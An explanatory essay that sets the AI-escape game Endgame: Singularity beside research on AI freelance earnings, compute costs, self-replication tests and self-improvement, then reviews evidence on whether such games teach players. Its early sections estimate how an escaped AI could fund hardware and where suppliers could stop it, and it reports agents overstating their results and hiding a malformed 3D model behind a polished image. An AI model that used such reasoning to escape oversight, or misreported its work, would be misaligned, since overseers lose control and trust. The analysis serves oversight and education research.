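An undetected AI still needs computers to run on. In Endgame: Singularity, the AI works jobs to earn money, buys processors with it, and uses them for research that leads to better-paid jobs. Researchers have measured something close to each of these steps in real AI systems, and some steps are much more realistic than others.

### Earning money

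No client in the game refuses the AI's work, but real clients are harder to please. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, videos and web games. They gave the brief and files for each project to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps without help. Human judges then decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's.

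In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money, so it did better on cheap jobs than on expensive ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the best score had risen to 41.3% by November 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about half that.

Some of the improvement came from spending more on each attempt. In 2025, an attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that three models it tested in 2026 each had up to 24 hours for a project, a spending cap of $50 or $150, and a second agent to criticise their work.

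Half the projects in the index paid $200 or less. The table shows what an agent would earn per attempt if every project paid $200 and clients paid only for work they would accept.

| Agent | Projects completed | Average income per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $5 | About $2 (average for all agents tested) |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 6.3% | $13 | Up to $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 8.3% | $17 | Up to $50 |
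| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 15.8% | $32 | Up to $150 |

Only the least capable agent clearly covers its costs, and it would fail 39 out of 40 clients. The others may make money too, because they may use less on average than the caps allow. But a higher success rate doesn't guarantee a bigger profit if each attempt uses far more compute. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the average income would be $83.

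An agent could avoid angry clients by handing in only its good work, but it would have to know which work was good. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about what they produce. It also built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

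The index covers only the work done after somebody has found the client and agreed the price. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients, working in a team or staying on for months. It also doesn't test whether an AI could open an account, build a reputation or get paid. The freelancers who supplied most of the projects had verified accounts and an average of 89 earlier jobs, whereas an escaped AI would start with none. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because they judged that AI could already do much of it, so in one respect the index understates what AI can earn.

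The AI in the game also has no competitors. If a real AI could do a $200 job with $50 of compute, so could anyone who paid to use a similar model, and some of them would charge only $100. An escaped AI's income would then fall as other models improved, unless it kept finding work they couldn't do.

### What a copy costs to run

In the game, a single stolen desktop is a useful base. A player in JWFokker's thread thought this understated the theft and suggested describing it as hundreds or thousands of infected machines.

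Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a better idea of how much hardware a capable AI needs. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory. A high-end graphics card for a home computer has 24 or 32 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, has 141. Eight H200s would barely hold the model, and Moonshot listed sixteen as the smallest standard setup for long texts.

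At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, sixteen chips cost $1,152 a day to rent. They draw about 11 kilowatts, excluding cooling, which is roughly as much as nine American homes. Smaller models can run on a desktop, but an AI that replaced itself with one would lose much of its ability.

At $200 a project, the AI would need about six paid projects a day to cover the rent. At Fable 5.2's success rate, it would have to attempt 14 a day, and eight clients would have reason to reject the work. This estimate is optimistic, because Kimi K2 is an older and weaker model than Fable 5.2. In Endgame: Singularity, humans become suspicious when they find a base, but failed jobs don't raise suspicion. In reality, as dissatisfied clients accumulated, they might be the first to ask who was doing the work.

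But the same sixteen chips can serve many copies at once. If 50 copies share them (another assumption), each costs about $23 a day, and once the chips are rented for the first copy, the other 49 add almost nothing to the bill. An AI with six paid projects a day would break even and never grow. With twelve, it would have $1,248 left after paying the rent, enough to rent another sixteen chips the next day. The game makes it much too easy to get started, but in reality, as in the game, growth can be quick once income exceeds costs.

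An AI could also buy access to a commercial model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second would cost about $173 a day, plus a charge for everything it read. But the copy would run on the company's machines, where the company could monitor it and switch it off.

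### Depending on suppliers

Players of Endgame: Singularity pay for a base and wait for it to be ready, and suppliers never run out. In 2026, companies with billions to spend couldn't always get what they wanted. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December, the market researcher IDC said that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of available memory-chip capacity. In November, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook listed grid-connection delays and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment among the limits on new data centres.

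One player in JWFokker's thread wanted to watch the AI cause power cuts across the world map as it grew, taking electricity from everyone else. In reality, companies building data centres in 2026 had to queue for electricity.

A chip shortage would matter less to an escaped AI that needs few chips than to one that needs many. A cloud provider might well have sixteen chips free, but an order for a million would compete with those of the largest companies in the world and be hard to overlook. Shortages would therefore slow an escaped AI most in the late stage, when it grows fastest in the games.

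An AI that rents computing power also depends on its providers. They can refuse a new customer or close an account over an unpaid bill, even if they don't suspect that the customer is an AI.

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from RepliBench, which tests whether models can obtain money and compute for themselves, along with other abilities an AI would need to copy itself. The institute concluded that the five models it tested were not a credible threat. They could rent computers from cloud providers, but struggled to pass customer identity checks and to keep copies running reliably.

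The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It met that standard in 9 groups when only the hardest versions counted. A model can meet it by succeeding on 7% of single tries, but outside a test, each failed try might alert somebody. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The five models are now well behind the best, so their results probably understate what current systems can do.

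### Whether more compute means faster research

In Endgame: Singularity, research speeds up until the player has nothing left to discover. Real AI systems now speed up some AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of research tasks that the company's agents completed rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

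*AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, in The Indian Express, describes an August study in which Anthropic had AI models look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. Each AI proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and kept what worked. The best AI method beat the proposals of experienced human researchers within six hours on average. The AI cost about $4 an hour to use, compared with $150 for a person.

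Gains like these can build on one another. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol made several efficiency improvements without human help, and that small improvements compound. Ten improvements of 5% each would make a system 63% more efficient, and it could then do more research on the same chips. Still, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

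AI helps with some research tasks much more than others, which limits how much it speeds up research overall. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If AI made four-fifths of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that four-fifths instantly, research would be only five times faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes this problem at OpenAI, where hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time.

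Finding new ideas seems to be one of those tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. In a separate test, the AI company Prime Intellect found that no agent came up with a fundamentally new method, although the better models chose experiments more wisely and ran them more carefully.

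More compute may not help an AI that uses it badly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but that wouldn't change how much of the budget the agents left unspent.

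METR (2026) observes that agents outperform people on research problems when the budget is small but fall behind when it is large. Extra spending stops helping agents sooner than it stops helping people. METR expects this to change eventually, and says that if it changed across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions. The games more or less assume that this change has already happened.

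Google DeepMind has given evidence for both sides. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November, The News International reported on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

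Both statements could be true. If each advance takes 30% more work than the one before, a laboratory has to do 30% more research to keep up its pace. AI could supply all of that extra work without making the line on the graph any steeper, because the line would have flattened without AI.

Whether the loop runs away depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings. Naam estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if an initial gain of 10 points led to a second gain of 1 or 2, a third of 0.1 to 0.4, and so on, the total would be between 11.1 and 12.5 points, which is a useful addition to the first gain but not runaway growth. If each gain led to another at least as large, the total would have no limit.

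Naam still expects very fast progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had achieved full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The runaway research in Endgame: Singularity is a poor description of AI research in 2026. It is a guess about what happens if the loop gets several times stronger, and nobody has shown that AI research couldn't come to work that way.

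### What the games should charge for

Making compute the scarce resource is a fair simplification. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff, which suggests they valued a given share of compute more than the same share of staff. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, more than twice the daily rent of the sixteen chips in the example above.

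A game can also fairly include compounding, as long as players realise that it can be weak. Each discovery could speed up research a little while making the next discovery harder. Players would then see their growth fade or take off depending on the sizes of these two effects, which they could try changing.

The stolen desktop in the game makes it look as if an AI could escape from anywhere, but a highly capable AI needs a rack of expensive chips and a steady supply of electricity. The game's costs are also misleading, because a player can always sell more work, and the only risk is that somebody finds a base.

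Leaving out suppliers probably distorts players' view of oversight the most. "Money" in Endgame: Singularity also stands for other resources, though the developer conceded in JWFokker's thread that nobody should earn interest on a stockpile of exotic materials. When one number covers cash, chips and electricity, the game has no chip maker or power company that could refuse to supply the player. Players learn to think of oversight as a search for hidden computers, and get no practice thinking about who controls the supply of new ones.

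Some group exercises also lack resource limits, and the game designer who took part in The Endgame criticised it for this. With limits, a team playing the government could slow a reckless company by delaying its chips or its grid connection, rather than having to rely on persuasion, threats or the game master's sympathy.

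## Whether players learn from these games

Players of these games often say they learned something, as one player of The Endgame did, but people can also feel that way because they enjoyed the game. Enjoyment, knowledge, concern about AI and later decisions are separate outcomes, and a game can affect one without affecting the others. Somebody might love Universal Paperclips but forget the argument behind it, or become frightened of AI without learning more about it.

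For most of the games, the only evidence is testimonials and usage figures:

| Game | Enjoyment | Knowledge | Concern about AI | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box experiment | Players' accounts | No data | Players' accounts | No data |
| Endgame: Singularity | Reviews and forum posts | No data | A few reviewers' remarks | No data |
| Universal Paperclips | Audience size and reviews | No data | Reviewers' remarks | No data |
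| Project Basilisk | Ratings, playing time and completion rates | No data | Players' comments | No data |
| The Treacherous Turn | Readers' comments | No data | No data | No data |
| Intelligence Rising | Player feedback | Perhaps in unpublished surveys | Perhaps in unpublished surveys | No data |

Intelligence Rising comes closest to having a proper evaluation. CSER says its team surveys participants before and after the game, observes them during play and collects the facilitators' assessments. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) and Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2025) both describe an evaluation by Lara Mani and colleagues as forthcoming, but the results don't appear to have been published since. The early paper by Avin and colleagues relied on feedback from players, which suggested that the game made them engage more with questions about AI's future.

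One stated purpose of Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. A survey could show that the game does this without showing that players' beliefs became more accurate.

### Experiments with AI lessons and warnings

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled trial of playing as an AI, though the AI is much tamer than those in the escape games. It tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which the player is a language model in training. The player predicts the next word in a text, imitates sample answers, and then picks whichever of two acceptable replies a scoring system rates higher. A number on the screen goes up or down with each choice.

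Of 274 American adults, 141 played LLMimic and 133 watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. An AI then tried to get each person to donate to a children's charity, give money for no particular cause, or book a featured hotel.

On a scale from 10 to 70, the players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, and the video group rated theirs at 51.4. The gap is about 0.58 standard deviations (*d* = 0.58). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. But these are self-ratings, and people's confidence can rise faster than their knowledge.

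Participants' choices about money and bookings are harder to dismiss. The players' odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than the video group's. If half the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the players would have been. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

It is also unclear whether the role-play caused the difference, because LLMimic taught players about emotional appeals and manipulation while the comparison group learned about AI's history. A few lines of text might have worked as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning gave people some protection when they read it before talking to an AI that tried to change their views. Comparing LLMimic with such a warning would show whether acting as the model adds anything.

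*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) compared an interactive lesson with a text version of the same lesson. About 200 people used web tutorials with adjustable settings, on subjects such as fairness and biased data. Another 200 read the text as a PDF, and 200 received no lesson. Everyone answered questions about realistic cases, such as an AI that ranks job applicants.

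Average scores rose from 53% to 67% among people who took the tutorial on how datasets shape an AI's output, but they also rose from 46% to 58% among people who had no lesson. Across all four subjects, after adjusting for earlier scores, the PDF readers finished about 1 percentage point behind the interactive group and the people with no lesson about 4 points behind, and either gap could easily be due to chance. Interaction may still have a modest benefit, since its true advantage over the PDF could be as large as 7 points, but these results give designers little reason to assume so. Zhao and colleagues are more positive, because people in the interactive group made significant gains in most subjects and seemed better at applying what they had learned to other subjects. How much people clicked and scrolled had little or no connection with how much they improved.

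Concern about AI is easier to change. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines and introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, and a control group read none. On a five-point scale, reading the headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another. It did not consistently reduce concern about more immediate harms. A two-hour game ought to have a larger effect than five headlines, but nobody has tested whether any of these games does.

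A live event raised concern too, though the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at an hour-long talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, was the speaker. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard someone argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one.

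The audience also became more confident in its estimates. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a gifted speaker or a good game could make people both more worried and more certain even with a bad argument.

### Bad News, a game about being the adversary

Psychologists have repeatedly tested Bad News, a free browser game that casts the player as the villain. The player spreads disinformation and tries to build up followers and credibility. The game rewards six techniques, including impersonating people, inventing conspiracy theories and provoking outrage. More than a million people have played it. Its makers compare it to a vaccine, because a small dose of manipulation is supposed to help players resist real manipulation.

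Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden published the first evaluation in 2019. About 14,000 people rated the reliability of headlines, played the game and rated the headlines again. They trusted the fake ones less the second time. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported similar success in a trial of 198 people with a control group.

Critics replied that a person can reject more fake headlines in two ways, by getting better at telling true from false or by trusting everything less. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of true and false headlines:

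| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Afterwards, if players discriminate better | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Afterwards, if players only distrust more | 60% | 20% | 70% |

A researcher who measures only belief in false headlines sees the same improvement in the last two rows. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two cases. A common measure of discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true headlines believed, *F* is the share of false ones believed, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. In the example, *d′* is 1.09 before the game, 1.68 if players discriminate better, and still 1.09 if they only become more distrustful.

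Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham applied this kind of analysis to the existing Bad News data in 2023. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that in all but two cases they found players had become more distrustful and no better at discriminating. The two sides disagree most where they use the same data. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, a 2022 paper by the game's researchers, reports that players became significantly better at telling manipulative content from the rest. In the critics' analysis of its larger experiment, the gain was 0.02 standard deviations.

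One of the two exceptions was the 2019 evaluation, in which the true headlines were so well known that players already rated them near the top of the scale. The other was a 2023 study by Iyengar and colleagues, in which 1,002 adults recruited through Indian universities improved by 0.45. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order for about half of them, the improvement disappeared.

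| Trial | Participants | Control group | Change in discrimination (*d*) | Change in distrust (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden | About 14,000 | No | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues | 198 | Yes | 0.09, could be chance | 0.47 |
| *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, first experiment | 1,216 | No | 0.02, could be chance | 0.37 |
| Iyengar and colleagues | 1,002 | No | 0.45 | 0.15 |
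| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 | No | About zero | 0.10, could be chance |

(The figures for trials with a control group are for the people who played Bad News.)

Seabrooke and colleagues acknowledge that the new study also has weaknesses. It had no control group, could detect only effects of about 0.3 or more, and included just two true headlines in each test. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a separate trial with 353 Canadian undergraduates and a control group, which also found more distrust and little if any gain in the ability to tell true news from false.

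The game's defenders have answered with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind improved discrimination without making people more distrustful in general. Van der Linden co-wrote it, just as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who began the criticism, co-wrote the newer critical study.

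In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford praises the new analysis for its open data and preregistration, but points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments like them doesn't help. Stafford now thinks it more likely that the method works, but still has some doubt. That seems fair, since the individual trials suggest that any gain in discrimination from playing Bad News alone is small. The game has been played a million times and studied for six years, but no one has settled whether it teaches what it is meant to teach.

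### More careful, or only more afraid

An escape game could make players better at telling dangerous AI systems from safe ones, or just more suspicious of all of them. Researchers could not tell which from a survey that measures only how worried players are.

General suspicion has some value if missing a danger is bad enough. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 AI systems, of which 10 are dangerous, and playing a game changes the official's judgements as in the last row of the invented example. The official now wrongly trusts 2 of the dangerous systems instead of 4, but wrongly distrusts 396 of the safe ones instead of 198. That is 99 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous system caught. This might be worthwhile if the systems could kill millions of people, but not if they only recommend films.

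Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that Bad News fails to improve players' ability to tell true news from false partly because it concentrates on spotting misinformation and teaches little about recognising true news. Most escape games have the same gap. Players of Endgame: Singularity never encounter an AI that is safe to leave running, so they don't practise recognising one. The AI Futures exercise may be better, since dice determine the AI's goals and the other players have to work out whether to trust it.

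Players also need feedback on their practice. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added exercises that told players which of their judgements were right. Players became better at telling real news from misinformation, mainly because they got better at recognising real news, a skill the game had neglected. The gains were small. In the largest experiment, with 2,558 people, discrimination rose by 0.06 with the exercises and fell by 0.05 without them, and Seabrooke and colleagues call the benefit negligible.

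Research on teaching games in general is more encouraging. A 2013 meta-analysis by Pieter Wouters and colleagues found that people learned more from such games than from conventional instruction, by 0.29 standard deviations, and retained more later, by 0.36. The games did better when teachers combined them with other instruction, when people played over several sessions, and when they played in groups. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise are group activities with an expert in the room, which favours them over a browser game played once, alone. But a debriefing can correct players' mistakes only if the person leading it knows the right answers. A facilitator may know little more than the players about how AI will develop, and could pass on a personal opinion with the authority of a teacher.

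### Sympathy for the AI

Playing as an escaped AI might make people root for it, or make a takeover seem like harmless fun. The reviewer who hoped that humans would let the AI in Endgame: Singularity coexist with them seems to have been rooting for it. Schulzke's warning that players judge a character less fairly once they are invested in it also suggests this could happen.

The limited experimental evidence is somewhat reassuring. In the LLMimic trial, trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale among people who played as the model, and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the video. The difference between the two falls could be chance, so playing as the model doesn't seem to have changed trust much more or less than watching the video did. Bad News also rewards players for behaving badly, and its critics complain that it makes players too suspicious of news rather than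 too fond of fakes. But LLMimic takes minutes, and its AI never resists anyone. Players who spend ten hours protecting a fugitive program may react differently, and no trial has tested that.

Sympathy for an AI is not always a mistake. A player might reasonably conclude that an AI could have interests that matter and that people should still be able to switch it off. A researcher testing whether a game had distorted a player's judgement would need to ask about these two beliefs separately, then check whether the player supports weaker oversight.

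Kokotajlo had a good reason for wanting The Treacherous Turn to be fun, but that doesn't show that players take the danger seriously afterwards, since they may remember a takeover as just a win in a game.

### Players who already agree

Most Intelligence Rising games included players who already worked on AI or were training to. They have little left to learn about the basic argument for AI risk, so a game might look ineffective even if it would teach a newcomer a lot.

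The Harvard survey shows how much this can matter:

| How much people had heard about the topic | Number | Average change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

The groups are small, and only two of the ten experts changed their answer. Even the newcomers were unusual, since they had chosen to attend an evening event about the end of the world, and their estimates beforehand were about as high as everyone else's. The audience's median was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

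Fan and colleagues solved this problem by recruiting strangers through a website that pays people to take part in research, but paid participants finish games that they would otherwise abandon. Most people who tried the first release of Project Basilisk abandoned it. If one in ten players finished a game and the rest learned nothing, its average effect on everyone who opened the page would be a tenth of the effect measured in a study where everyone finished.

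Games meant for training can still be useful to people who already worry about AI, because these players can learn how agreements fall apart or which decisions come too late. Studies of such players should test their decisions rather than measure whether their concern changed.

### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could randomly assign people to play an escape game, take part in a refereed exercise, read an essay with the same content, or play an unrelated game. Comparing the escape game with the essay would show whether playing teaches people more than reading does, which the Bad News trials mostly didn't test.

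Many trials of Bad News gave the control group Tetris, which differs from it in nearly every way. Seabrooke and colleagues instead recommend a control that shares the material and the game elements but leaves out the training. For a game in which the player is an AI trying to escape, researchers could keep the rules and change the story, so that the player is a smuggler hiding warehouses from the police. If players of the smuggler version learned as much about overseeing AI as players of the AI version, the lesson would have come from the rules for hiding and growing rather than from the story.

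Everyone would take the same tests immediately after the session and again three months later. Leder and colleagues note that the effects of games like Bad News decay unless players strengthen their memory, so a test on the day could overstate the lasting effects of all the games. People who hadn't designed any of the materials would write the questions, and half the participants would get each set first, to avoid the problem in the Indian study.

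Knowledge is the simplest outcome to test. Researchers might ask players why a lab that wants to be careful would still hurry, or whether ten hidden computers are safer than one if a single clue exposes them all.

Beliefs are harder to test, because nobody knows the true probability of an AI takeover. Researchers can still check calibration, which means whether things that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Participants could estimate results that are already on record but that they are unlikely to know, such as how often a model stopped when Anthropic replayed an incident with a reminder. They could also forecast events that would be settled before the second test. Researchers could score these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. If six out of ten possible AI incidents happen, someone who gave each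 a 50% chance scores 0.25, and someone whom the game had frightened into saying 90% every time scores 0.33.

To test decisions, researchers could give participants a new case three months later and ask them to spend a fixed safety budget or decide whether to release a model. Some cases would call for caution and others for going ahead. Judges who didn't know which group each participant had been in would score the answers. Tracking what officials and engineers did at work would be even better, but few employers would agree to that.

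The trial would be large but not impossible. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 393 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 across all four groups, before allowing for dropouts. The refereed exercise would need more people. Players in the same session share a referee and hear the same arguments, so eight of them provide less evidence than eight people who played separately. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from differences between sessions, that group would need about 670 people in 84 sessions. At roughly four hours each, the usual length of an Intelligence Rising game, those sessions would take about 340 hours of refereeing, compared with the almost 200 hours that the game's facilitators put in over four years.

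A cheaper version of the study could leave out the refereed exercise and compare only the escape game, the essay and the smuggling game. It would not test the format officials are most likely to use, but it could run entirely online. Researchers could then debrief half of each group to see whether discussing the game matters more than playing it.
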